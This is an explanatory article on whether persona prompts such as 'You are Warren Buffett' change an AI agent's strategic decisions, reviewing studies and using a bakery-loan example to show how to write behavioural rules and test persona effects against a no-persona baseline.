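# Persona prompts as advisers to AI agents: whether named characters change strategic decisions, and how reliably

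## What persona prompts are and what people expect from them

A persona prompt instructs a language model to act or advise as a given character. Some persona prompts name a real or fictional individual, with or without a description (a named persona). Others give only traits, a role or a background, such as "a cautious retail investor" (a described persona). People use persona prompts to set a chatbot's manner, produce dialogue and simulate survey respondents. They also use them to try to improve an AI agent's strategic decisions, by having it think as, or consult, a character with a good record.

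Suppose an agent runs the finances of a bakery with one profitable shop. It can see the accounts and a bank's loan offer, and it has two plans to choose from. The cautious plan opens a second shop next year out of savings. The fast plan borrows to open four this year. The owner would like a famous investor's judgement on this, and she can ask for it in three ways:

- "You are Warren Buffett. Choose a plan."
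- "Work out what Warren Buffett would advise here, then choose a plan."
- "Consult Warren Buffett, Jeff Bezos and Estée Lauder. Let each of them advise, then choose a plan."

The wordings give the character different roles. An agent told "You are Warren Buffett" does everything in character, with no separate adviser. If the owner instead asks what Buffett would advise, the model writes the advice and then decides in its usual role. The advice may not affect the decision, but the owner can read it and compare the two. If the agent consults a panel of several personas, it also needs a way to turn their opinions into one action, such as a vote, a summary or the owner's own judgement.

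Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tested personas in PERIL, a board game of world domination. Certain personas associated with strategic thinking improved play, but only when a mediator, an extra step between the persona and the game, translated the persona into heuristic values.

### What people hope for

People who recommend panels tend to want protection from flattery. Alexandra Samuel, who writes the newsletter *Thrive at Work* and described her method in *The Wall Street Journal*, asks for a "team of rivals". Her prompt has the model create ten personas with different ideologies and stakes. Half represent her audience, and at least two of these are sceptics. The other half are insiders and gatekeepers, including a contrarian and someone with competing interests. The personas react to her material and argue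 openly with one another. The model then writes up three options, unless she asks for a different number, and notes who would fight for each and who would oppose it. She illustrates the method with a small strategic decision. She has just handed in a book manuscript, feels flat, cannot take a proper holiday and wants to know how to get her energy back for the next project.

The model invents all ten characters and gives each a memorable name. The prompt also instructs the model to make them interrupt, push back and show friction, so a lively debate in the output is weak evidence that the question was contentious.

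In *AI as executive advisor*, an article for Thomson Reuters, Engelland (2026) makes the business case for the same design, a structured panel of personas that disagree. Engelland argues that executives can easily ignore a single authoritative answer when it is unwelcome and exploit it when it is convenient. That is plausible, but it is less clear that a panel solves the problem, since an executive who has already chosen a plan can side with whichever persona supports it.

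Sometimes a persona's name is little more than a label. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for the life sciences, gives the example of a literature-review specialist named Bohr, one of a team of AI agents that also includes a project manager and a robot technician. Presumably the job description guides the agent, and the name isn't meant to elicit the physicist's own views.

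### How persona text acts on a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the most probable token.

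An agent is a language model with tools and memory that can carry out tasks by itself. The bakery agent might query the accounts, read the reply, write out its reasoning and then call a function that submits the loan application. The model generates the query, the reasoning and the function call that commits the bakery to the debt in the same way, by sampling words.

The persona usually sits in the system prompt, which *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) defines as the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user turn. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), system prompts last through the conversation and take precedence over user messages, which mostly concern the immediate request, while text returned by tools ranks lowest. The same paper collected 1,309 system prompts, and *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro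 Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) reports that over 90% of them contain role and identity instructions. That figure mostly reflects single-purpose custom chatbots, which account for 1,107 of the prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* examined 407 leaked and reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors and found that most of the text is operational specification. Nearly all system prompts therefore seem to include a line about who the assistant is, but often among many other instructions.

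A line such as "You are Warren Buffett" changes the text on which the model's probabilities depend. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set in training. It also adds no facts about the bakery, whose accounts and loan offer stay the same. A persona prompt that includes a biography does add the facts in the biography.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an account of why that can matter so much. In the first phase of training a model learns to predict how documents continue, and many documents are about people or by them. To continue a speech by Barack Obama well, a model needs something like a model of Obama. So it learns to simulate a large cast of characters, real and fictional. A later phase, post-training, adjusts the weights so that one character, the helpful Assistant, answers by default. A prompt works differently: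 it conditions the model, in the sense in which one conditions a probability distribution. In an idealised form,

p(next word | text) = Σ p(character | text) × p(next word | character, text),

where the sum runs over all the characters the model can simulate. Post-training has put most of the weight on the Assistant. A persona prompt moves some of it to characters that fit the name or the description.

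This account is useful, but the formula should not be read as a description of how a model works internally. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds the concern that the account may become less accurate over time, because developers substantially scaled up post-training during 2025 and models with more of it may behave less like simulated characters.

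Sampedro Mazon and colleagues studied directly what a role prompt does inside two small open models. They recorded the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it works, while the models answered questions under an occupational role, then subtracted the activations for the same questions under the default prompt. The difference was stable when they repeated the extraction, and it distinguished even a mergers lawyer from a professor of corporate law. Adding it back while the model answered without a role prompt raised the share of coherent answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but by at most 7.0 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The role prompt therefore shifts the activations in a repeatable direction, but a direction that passes every stability test may still have little effect on behaviour.

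The size of a persona's effect on a choice has a convenient measure. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, take the log odds of answer A against answer B,

z = log p(A) − log p(B),

and compare z under two prompts that differ in one attribute, for instance a higher or a lower tolerance for risk. The same arithmetic works against the no-persona baseline, meaning the same model on the same task with the persona text removed. Say the bakery agent, without a persona, picks the fast plan in 70% of runs; that tendency is its default policy. With Buffett's name in the prompt it picks the fast plan in 40%. The log odds go from 0.85 to −0.41, a shift of about −1.25.

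That is a large effect, but the owner could easily miss it. If she runs the agent once with the name and once without, the two runs will make the same choice 46% of the time. Another 12% of the time, the agent with the persona will make the bolder choice, which is the opposite of the real tendency. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. If the choice came down to a single word, the agent would always pick the more likely option, so the drop from 70% to 40% would look like a complete reversal, and a drop from 70% to 55% would look like no change.

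### What a famous name adds

A persona prompt can state the trait that is supposed to matter, as in "an investor who avoids debt", or it can give only a name, such as "Warren Buffett". Given only a name, the model draws on whatever its training text associates with it, including interviews, shareholder letters, biographies, other people's opinions, many quotations and some misquotations. A name is attractive because it replaces a description that the agent's owner might need pages to write, and might write badly.

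Training text records what people wrote about someone at least as much as what that person decided. Writers repeat a good anecdote for decades, while a deal that an investor quietly turned down may leave no trace. So there is reason to suspect that a name in a prompt leads the model to draw on the person's reputation, and that this reputation is more consistent than the person's actual decisions.

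An experiment on public figures fits this suspicion but doesn't quite prove it. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from thirty episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as the politicians, journalists and business people who had answered them on air. They showed the real and generated answers to a cross-section of 948 people in Britain. Participants who saw one answer at a time rated the generated ones as more authentic, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. When the answers were shown side by side, the gap shrank to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Yet participants judged roughly half of the generated answers to be different in content from the real ones, and only about a third to be similar. Similarity of content had hardly any relation to how authentic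 an answer seemed (a correlation of −0.16).

When Herbold and colleagues put a real answer under a random speaker's name, its authenticity score fell. Participants did respond to the match between speaker and answer, then, but an answer evidently didn't have to be the speaker's own to seem to match. The generated answers may have seemed authentic partly because they were also more coherent and more to the point than answers on live television tend to be. The study also tested debate answers rather than decisions with money at stake. Even so, its result is a reason for caution when an imitation of Buffett sounds like him.

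Models also know more about some people than others. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), which concerns social media influencers, points out that models often know fictional characters from training but have limited familiarity with many real individuals. A prompt that names the bakery owner's shrewd but obscure uncle may produce little more than a generic uncle. *PersonaArena* (2026) notes a drawback of fictional characters, whose traits are often exaggerated in a way that real people's are not. The paper also surveys earlier work on named figures, which it describes as concerned largely with coherent personality and linguistic style, and cites an interview-based test in which imitating the language alone was not enough. Style is the easiest part of a persona to notice, but it does not help the bakery.

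### Four questions about one decision

Asking whether a persona prompt works combines four questions: whether the decision changed, whether it changed in the intended direction, whether the named person would have decided that way (fidelity), and whether the decision improved.

The owner thinks her agent is too fond of debt, and adds Buffett's name to make it more careful. Suppose the agent drops the fast plan and proposes to borrow even more, in order to buy the rival bakery across the road, because Buffett buys whole companies. The decision has changed, in the wrong direction. Or suppose the agent rejects both plans and leaves the savings in the bank. That is more careful, as she wanted, but if the real Buffett would have looked at the same accounts and opened the second shop, the agent has moved in the right direction and still failed on fidelity. Now let it open the second shop, just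 as he would have. His patience may suit an investor with vast reserves and be wrong for a bakery whose competitors are signing leases this month. If bakeries in that position generally do worse with the cautious plan, the advice was faithful and the decision got worse. (One bad year would not settle this, since a good decision can have bad luck.)

A yes to a more demanding question does not guarantee a yes to a less demanding one either. An agent may decide exactly as the named person would because it would have made that decision anyway. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, gives a clear example of a persona that had no effect. The persona of one character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. At a point where that persona calls for force, she backs down and takes a more cautious course, as does the model without her persona. Characters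 in the study could represent their personas accurately in interviews and still make the default decision. Much of the models' high adherence (the share of decisions that fall within what the persona calls for) reflected agreement between the persona and what the model did by default. A test therefore has to run the decision again without the persona.

Zhou and colleagues remark that producing a change is the easy part. In *THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark built on stock trading, a GPT model without a persona chose to hold in 90.0% of its decisions on Apple shares and 75.1% on Tesla. Under plain persona prompts, all 24 comparisons of trading actions with the no-persona baseline showed significant differences. Personas therefore changed those traders' decisions, but the other three questions remain open. A stronger reaction to a persona is not necessarily more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues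 compared models with human surveys, choosing the more responsive version of a model could worsen the fit to people's answers. Adjusting the temperature largely removed this loss of fit, but not the errors in how the model ranked groups of people.

### From described personas to named ones

Most controlled evidence on persona prompts concerns personas that are described rather than named. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated general population, while 11% dealt with simulated or fictional characters. They did not count named individuals separately, so "most" is an inference from their categories. Of the eight sample prompts they print, only "Speak like Muhammad Ali" names anyone. The rest describe a kind of person, such as "You are a conservative person."

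The imbalance arises partly because much of this research uses personas as stand-ins for survey respondents. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes how researchers build them from attributes such as age, country, education and career goals. Descriptions also make experiments easier to interpret. If a prompt specifies "high tolerance for risk", it is clear which way the decision should move. Buffett's name evokes thrift, patience, very large acquisitions and a folksy manner, so if the decision changes, an experimenter cannot tell which of these caused it.

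A result about "a risk-averse investor" makes it plausible that a name with that reputation would have a similar effect, but this is an inference, and there is evidence that such inferences need care even between described personas. Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and its trained version, and worked out how training had strengthened or weakened each effect. They then used the pattern from one pair to predict another. In 40 of 42 attempts, the borrowed pattern, scaled by a single adjustable strength, predicted worse than multiplying every effect by the same number. Rewording the prompt also reduced what carried over, although changing only its examples or the country it mentioned often did little harm. "You are risk-averse" and "You are Warren Buffett" differ by much more than a rewording. The models had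 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest ones now in use, and larger models may be steadier.

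## Writing a persona so that it reaches the agent's actions

The bakery's owner can write the same adviser as a bare name ("Advise as Warren Buffett would"), a description of traits ("You are a patient, disciplined investor who dislikes debt") or explicit decision rules ("If the shop could not meet the repayments after a 30% fall in sales, do not submit the loan application"). Any of the three will probably make the agent sound more careful, but they differ in how much they leave the model to decide when it chooses which function to call.

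A bare name can guide the agent in situations nobody planned for. If the landlord suddenly offers to sell the building, a model trained on a lot of text about Buffett can draw on it to decide. A trait description gives the owner more control, since she can strengthen the dislike of debt without changing the other traits, and it also works for a character who isn't in the training data. But the model still has to work out whether "patient" means opening one shop next year or four this year. Rules specify that choice in advance, and anyone can check the agent's log to see whether it followed them. However, they don't cover the landlord's offer, and their quality depends on the judgment of the person who wrote them.

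Rules may also make the name unnecessary, even if the name helped the owner find them. If the prompt already contains the test the loan has to pass, putting "Warren Buffett" at the top may add little except a folksy tone.

### Adjectives reach self-descriptions first

Researchers often assign traits with a few adjectives. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) used prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Models given such prompts tend to describe themselves accordingly, but their decisions reflect the assigned traits less reliably.

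*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between self-descriptions and decisions in 14 models. It uses short scenarios in which the model picks a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains its choice. It includes only the 11 scenarios in which people's decisions correlated with their scores on a personality questionnaire. For most models, an assigned persona showed up more consistently in the questionnaire than in the decisions. Bigger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Within the Qwen3 family, the gap grew from 0.234 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 1.541 in the largest, compared with 0.445 for people, although those models may also differ in training. A small gap can also mean that the model hardly shows a persona, as with the smallest model, whose gap was only 0.189 because both its self-descriptions and its decisions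 stayed near the middle of the scale.

Yang and colleagues also tried having the model answer three questions before deciding: what its traits are, which of them the situation involves, and how it should act to stay consistent with them. This narrowed the gap in 12 of 13 models. The bakery owner could add those questions to her prompt in a minute, but the model would still decide what "patient" means for a loan.

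### Turning personas into weights

Licato and colleagues used a more elaborate translation step in PERIL, a game similar to Risk. Players place units on a map, attack their neighbours and redeploy, and whoever occupies every region wins. Before the game, the language model gives a weight from 0 to 100 to each heuristic on a list, such as attacking the player with the fewest units, attacking when outnumbered, or ending the turn. During play, software rather than the model chooses the moves. It scores each legal move with these weights and draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A persona can affect the game only through the weights, so PERIL is a fairly clean test of whether a description affects actions.

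All the personas were descriptions rather than named characters. Licato and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate 175,000 synthetic descriptions for strategic thinking, military experience, likely skill at PERIL, risk-taking, and whether the text described actions or a character. An algorithm then picked 50 personas with widely spread ratings, including a retired CIA officer and a young child laughing uncontrollably at a street performer.

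Four models (GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3 8B and Mistral Small) converted these personas into weights by two methods. In direct choice, the model read the persona and the heuristics and set the weights itself. In the questionnaire method, it responded in character to statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions", without seeing which weights each answer would affect. Answering "very true" to that statement adds 2 points to five heuristics that fit it, including placing units near the weakest player, and subtracts 2 points from five opposite ones.

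Software then turns the points into weights. Let r be a heuristic's points divided by the most it could have received. The published formula is

w = max(0, λ × r/5 + 5) if r ≤ 0,

w = min(100, λ × 95r + 5) if r > 0,

with λ = 0.5. Take the answer "very true" and suppose, for simplicity, that no other statement affects the same heuristics. Placing units near the weakest player has r = 1, so its weight is 0.5 × 95 + 5 = 52.5. Placing them near the strongest has r = −1, so its weight is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 5 = 4.9. The default weight is 5. One emphatic answer thus multiplies a weight by more than ten and lowers its opposite by 2%. An answer of "very false" does the reverse: placing units near the strongest player gets 52.5, and placing them near the weakest gets 4.9. Either way, the questionnaire can raise a weight far above the default but can hardly push one below it.

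This looks like a misprint, because the lower limit of 0 would never apply to the formula as printed. If the formula multiplied r by 5 instead of dividing it, weights would range from 0 to 100 at λ = 1, and the disfavoured heuristic in the example would get 2.5. But the published results don't seem to fit that version either. Licato and colleagues compare opposite heuristics by dividing the larger weight by the smaller. For one pair of attack heuristics, GPT-4o's average ratio appears to be about 48 higher under the questionnaire than under direct choice, yet the ratio can be at most 10.7 with the printed formula and 21 with the corrected one. Anyone who wants to reuse the method should check the code.

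For the tournament, the 50 players met in random pairs for 49 rounds, which makes 1,225 games per run. Each method had its own two runs. Licato and colleagues then correlated the players' final skill ratings with the traits that GPT-4o-mini had seen in their descriptions. For GPT-4o the results were:

| Rated trait | Questionnaire, run 1 | Questionnaire, run 2 | Direct choice, run 1 | Direct choice, run 2 |
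|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic thinking | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Military experience | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Likely skill at PERIL | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Personas that sounded strategic won more with the questionnaire but not with direct choice. Llama 4 showed the same pattern, with questionnaire correlations as high as 0.69. Mistral mostly did too, but the pattern was weaker in Llama 3. In Llama 4, direct choice also produced a few correlations of up to 0.38, but most disappeared when the model generated its weights again.

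Risk-taking had no clear relation to winning, except in the second of Mistral's two sets of weights (0.45 and 0.34). That is not very surprising, since boldness can win or lose a war game. Rated risk-taking still correlated with many of the weights in GPT-4o's questionnaire results, but not always in the expected direction. The personas rated as risk-takers gave *less* weight to attacking when outnumbered (−0.65), possibly because many of them were also soldiers or strategists who would know the dangers. Someone who writes "risk-taker" into a persona and expects reckless attacks could therefore get the opposite.

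The rankings also varied between runs. The two final rankings correlated at only 0.278 under the questionnaire, just short of statistical significance, against 0.524 under direct choice. Licato and colleagues found this counter-intuitive and left it unexplained. By a rough calculation, if strategic thinking were the only thing the two questionnaire rankings had in common, they would correlate at about 0.49 × 0.40 ≈ 0.20, which is most of the agreement observed. The same calculation for direct choice gives roughly zero, so the personas that kept winning there did so for reasons that had almost nothing to do with how strategic they sounded.

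Every player in these tournaments had a persona, and the two methods never played each other. The results therefore show which personas beat which others, and not that a persona beats having none. The trait ratings also came from a language model, so the correlations partly show that two models share ideas about who would be good at conquering the world. (Fifth place in one run went to a person with a fear of throwing things away.)

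*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason why a questionnaire would help. The researchers asked 11 models either about broad personality traits or about what they intended to do in a particular task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. Answers about specific intentions predicted behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.40 over three tasks, though only 0.22 in a card game about risk. Broad traits predicted almost nothing, with correlations of 0.06 or 0.07 at best. PERIL's statements about contested regions are much closer to specific intentions than to personality traits.

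When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, most models' answers no longer corresponded to their behaviour. Persona prompts made the answers more consistent across conversations but did not make the models' behaviour match them. PERIL avoids this problem because software stores the answers as weights. If the bakery agent answers a questionnaire about debt on Monday, the owner shouldn't expect those answers to govern a loan decision on Thursday unless they are still in the prompt or a program enforces them.

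### The story around the task

An agent's task description can affect its behaviour more than its persona does. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games that differ only in their story and props. In one the agent traces a disease outbreak on an island, in another it fixes a company's computer fault, and in the third it solves a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages, six locations and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving.

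Three models played all three games with ten described personas, such as a methodical reader, a quick and intuitive learner and a sociable collaborator. Each persona played seven scenarios three times per game and model, which makes 1,890 sessions. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. GPT-4o, for example, spent 58% of its actions on reading in the computer game and 24% in the outbreak game, while talking went from 6% to 29%. (The one exception among the four kinds of action was moving, where the persona mattered slightly more than the story for Llama.)

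Wang and colleagues attribute these habits to the models' training text, in which doctors consult, engineers read documentation and detectives examine evidence. They replaced the verbs in the action menu with meaningless codes to test whether the wording was responsible. The habits remained, and talking in the outbreak game rose from 31% to 52%. The habits did not reliably improve results. Extra reading helped in the computer game, but extra talking in the outbreak game correlated negatively with success for GPT-4o (−0.29) and weakly positively for Llama.

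The personas' effects did not seem to carry over from story to story. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten personas from behaviour in one game, then tested it on another. It was right 10.4% of the time, while guessing would give 10%. This result probably understates the personas' effects, because the classifier was apparently reacting to the change of story. In four of the six pairings, it labelled most sessions as the sociable collaborator (97% of them in one pairing). A second measure subtracts each game's average behaviour, then scores how consistently a persona departs from that average across games, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is none. Five of the ten personas scored above zero in all three models, and the sociable collaborator averaged 0.44.

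Within a single story, personas explained up to 64% of the variance in some behaviours, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. Personas also changed what THEATRON's traders did, and those traders worked in a single setting too. An agent that handles only one bakery's finances is in much the same position, so poor transfer should worry its owner less than it should worry someone who reuses a favourite persona for hiring, purchasing and customer complaints. Even so, the bakery owner might get different advice if she described the loan as a growth opportunity rather than as a debt proposal. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues changed the whole domain and not just the framing, but she could easily check it.

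Wang and colleagues suggest that some personas carried over because they contained behavioural anchors, meaning wording that maps directly onto an action the agent can take. For example, "prefers conversation" maps onto the talk action, but "focuses on the big picture" doesn't match any available action. Across the models and personas, the number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variation in consistency. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues counted anchors by looking for behaviour that departed from the average in the same direction in every game, which is close to the definition of consistency.

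Their experiment on wording is better evidence. It changed a collaborator who "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" into one who "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". The meaning is about the same, but the words for talking are gone. In 63 GPT-4o sessions per version, consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01, a drop of 95%. That percentage slightly overstates the result, since 0.22 was not high to begin with and most of the fall came from one pair of games. The rewrite is also much harder to read, so some of the effect may be due to jargon rather than missing anchors. A second persona, which aims to examine every source once, fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after similar treatment. But elsewhere the same paper reports the original version's consistency with GPT-4o as about zero, so it is hard to know how far to trust this replication.

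A useful anchor has to favour some actions over others, so adding more action words is not enough. The persona that examines every source contains four action words but ranked ninth of ten for consistency, because those words apply equally to every action. The quick and intuitive learner contains none but ranked second, because skimming and moving on is a distinctive way to behave.

Explicit rules had the largest effects. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to one activity (reading, talking or testing), it did more of that activity in eight of nine combinations of instruction and game. The story still influenced how far the agent complied. In the mansion game, the instruction to run tests had no effect, although tests made up less than a fifth of GPT-4o's actions there. Wang and colleagues say the story had already raised testing to its limit. A shortage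 of things to test might also explain the result, since the agent could use each source only once per stage.

### A famous name turned into rules

All of these experiments used described personas. *FundaPod* (Zhu, Zheng and Chen, 2026) presents an investment research system that can use named ones. It builds an AI analyst from an investor's letters, interviews and books. A program extracts the investor's typical judgements and habits of style, and a language model uses them to fill in a fixed template that covers traits, heuristics, attitude to risk, preferred evidence and manner of speaking. The system then adds instructions about what data the analyst needs and what it should produce. Users can inspect and edit the result at every step. FundaPod also accepts personas made elsewhere, and its main example is an open-source pack of instructions for thinking like Warren Buffett.

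The pack, which is available as SkillsCat's *Buffett Investment Thinking System*, tells the model that it is "not applying formulas" but thinking as Buffett does. It then supplies a great many rules. An analysis starts with eight questions:

- Can the analyst explain in one paragraph how the business makes money?
- Will the company still exist in ten years, and be more competitive?
- Could a determined competitor copy its main advantage?
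- Could it raise prices by 5–10% without losing many customers?
- Do its profits turn into cash?
- Could it survive a 30% fall in revenue?
- Are its managers honest about problems?
- Is the price far enough below what the business is worth?

Two "no" answers call for a strong justification, and four mean the analyst should move on. Dishonest management is an automatic veto. Further rules set the required discount, from 20–30% for a very predictable business to 40–50% for an uncertain one. The four reasons to sell are a severely excessive price, the destruction of the company's competitive advantage, a problem with management's integrity, and a much better opportunity elsewhere.

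Rules like these are easy to check, and these contain a mistake. "No" is the bad answer to seven of the questions, but a company whose advantage nobody can copy also gets a "no" on the third. An agent that counts every "no" as bad will hold that strength against the company. A capable model will probably see what the author meant, but the bakery owner shouldn't rely on that when she writes her own rules.

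Zhu and colleagues compared two memos on the chip company NVIDIA, one produced with an ordinary template and the other with the Buffett pack. Both were based on the same filings, market data and news. The ordinary memo ran to 39 lines and set out the investment case, the risks and the evidence that would change its conclusion, such as a gross margin below 70%. The Buffett memo ran to 389 lines, worked through the pack's sections and ended with "Don't Buy", on the grounds that the price of $235 a share left no margin of safety. It gave roughly $77 to $115 as the price range for reconsidering.

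The pack clearly changed what the memo covered. Its effect on the decision is harder to establish because the pack requires a verdict, while the ordinary template, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, has no section for one. The pack also left the model some discretion. It tells the analyst to stop if a company is outside its circle of competence, meaning the businesses it understands well enough to judge. The model placed NVIDIA in a "boundary area", leaning outside, but continued because the company's finances were so extraordinary.

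The comparison covers one company, and Zhu and colleagues did not score either memo for quality. They also never tested the name and the rules separately, for example by deleting "Warren Buffett" and keeping the eight questions, or the reverse. The rules would seem to matter more, because under the pack's instructions the model must read the supplied reference files and not rely on what it already knows. Most of the second memo's distinctive features, including the questions, the verdict and the recommended price, correspond to explicit instructions in the pack. An unnamed analyst persona with the same instructions might well have produced much the same memo in a less folksy voice.

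### One persona, rewritten

Suppose the bakery's owner has written this:

"You are a prudent, patient and disciplined adviser with high standards and a long-term outlook, in the tradition of Warren Buffett."

None of these adjectives names anything that the agent can do. It can read the accounts and the loan offer, calculate, ask the owner a question, choose either plan, submit the loan application, or leave the savings in the bank. A rewritten persona attaches each adjective to some of those actions:

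| Adjective | Behavioural anchor |
|---|---|
| Disciplined | Before comparing the plans, read the last 24 months of accounts and the whole loan offer. |
| High standards | If a figure you need is missing, ask the owner for it. Do not estimate it. |
| Prudent | Cut the existing shop's sales by 30%. The fast plan passes only if the cash left each month covers the loan repayments. The cautious plan passes only if it leaves six months of fixed costs in savings. |
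| Long-term outlook | If one plan passes, choose it. If both pass, choose the one with the higher expected profit over ten years, even if it earns less this year. |
| Patient | If neither plan passes, leave the savings in the bank and repeat the tests when the next quarter's accounts arrive. |

Say the shop sells $50,000 of bread and cakes a month. Its fixed costs are $20,000, and ingredients and other variable costs take 40% of sales. After a 30% fall, sales are $35,000 and variable costs are $14,000, which leaves $1,000 after fixed costs. The loan would cost $9,000 a month, so the fast plan fails. The owner has $200,000 in savings, and a second shop would cost $70,000. The remaining $130,000 would cover more than six months of fixed costs, so the agent opens the second shop. If the existing shop sold $80,000 a month with the same fixed costs, it would have $13,600 left after the fall, and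 the fast plan would pass too. The agent would then have to compare ten-year profits and might well borrow.

That last possibility is worth building in. "Never borrow" would be an even clearer anchor, but it would lead to the same answer to every loan offer, however good. The original adjectives have the opposite problem, because a model could choose either plan and stay in character. It could call the fast plan prudent because competitors are signing leases, or the cautious plan prudent because it avoids debt.

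The 30% test comes from the Buffett pack. The owner set the six months of fixed costs and the other thresholds herself, so she shouldn't present them as Buffett's. His name no longer appears in the persona. She could put it back for cases the rules don't cover, such as the landlord's offer to sell the building, but those are also the cases where the agent's actions will be hardest to predict.

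## Testing whether the persona changed the decision

Suppose the bakery's owner switches to a different model, finds it too cautious about growth, and tells it to advise as Jeff Bezos would. The agent then applies for the loan. She can learn very little from one run, because the agent might have borrowed without the Bezos persona, might not borrow if she ran it again, and might also have borrowed if the persona were any confident stranger.

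### The choice and the baseline

The owner first needs to define the choice and how she will score it. Each run could end in the fast plan, the cautious plan, money left in the bank, or something else, and she can tell which from the agent's function calls. She should also pick her main measure, such as the share of runs that end in the fast plan, before she sees any results, because anyone who compares enough features of two sets of runs will find one that differs by chance.

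The test must change only the persona and keep the rest of the prompt the same word for word, because Wang and colleagues found that the story around a task can affect an agent more than its persona does. This is harder when the decision follows a long exchange. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents and gave it 20 published cases of a disease that compresses the spinal cord in the neck. The agents reported each case and assessed its risks once, and every later run replayed those statements so that the evidence stayed the same. Only the prompts of the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy varied. The chair chose from a fixed list that included operating now, doing more tests first and postponing the decision.

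If the evidence isn't frozen, a small early difference between two agents' answers can grow. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with and without an assigned role, in conversations of three to five turns with a simulated user. The opening prompts differed only in the role, but the simulated user then reacted to different answers, so Ji and colleagues treat the later turns as a description of how each conversation went and not as a clean measurement of the role's effect. The bakery owner would have the same problem if one agent asked her a question and the other didn't.

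The no-persona baseline removes only the persona. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) deleted the personality text from its simulated help-seekers and used a program to confirm that the biography and task remained byte-for-byte identical.

A no-persona baseline isn't neutral. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), four models did a task about food and then filled in a questionnaire about eating disorder symptoms. Without a persona, their scores had a standard deviation of 2.30 across models. With a persona who had no eating disorder and was comfortable with her body, it fell to 0.11. The no-persona baseline measures one model's default policy, so the owner needs a new baseline whenever she changes models.

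She should also keep the failed runs. Ji and colleagues found that a role lowered compliance with explicit instructions, such as a required format or length, by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. If the Bezos persona makes the agent return more answers that her software can't read, and she discards them, she will be comparing all of the baseline runs with only some of the Bezos runs.

### Repeating every condition

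The same agent often decides differently when nothing has changed. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyse the same data repeatedly, and two runs reached different conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models gave the better answer to each of 500 prompts, then repeated the whole exercise at temperature zero. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out.

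Yorke's remedy is to measure how often two conditions disagree and subtract how often each disagrees with itself. For a choice between two options, the arithmetic is simple. If the agent picks the fast plan with probability p without the persona and q with it, then

disagreement between conditions = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p),

average disagreement within conditions = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q),

and the difference between them is (p − q)². Say p is 30% and q is 45%. A run with the persona and a run without it will disagree 48% of the time, which looks like a powerful effect. But two runs under the same prompt would disagree about 46% of the time on average, so the persona accounts for only about two points of that 48%. It is much easier to see the effect by comparing the shares, 30% and 45%, than by comparing runs one pair at a time.

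Small numbers of runs can even get the direction wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an estimated effect that went from +23.3 to −9.3 percentage points when the researchers repeated what was nominally the same experiment. Its rule is to label any single-run result "unreplicated" and not count it as evidence of an effect. Persona studies can set a similar threshold. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave each persona the same personality questionnaire twice with nothing in between, and counted a later change as real only if it exceeded 95% of the differences between those two attempts. (Studies of long runs can use a related ratio, of the distance between personas to the distance between repeats of one persona.)

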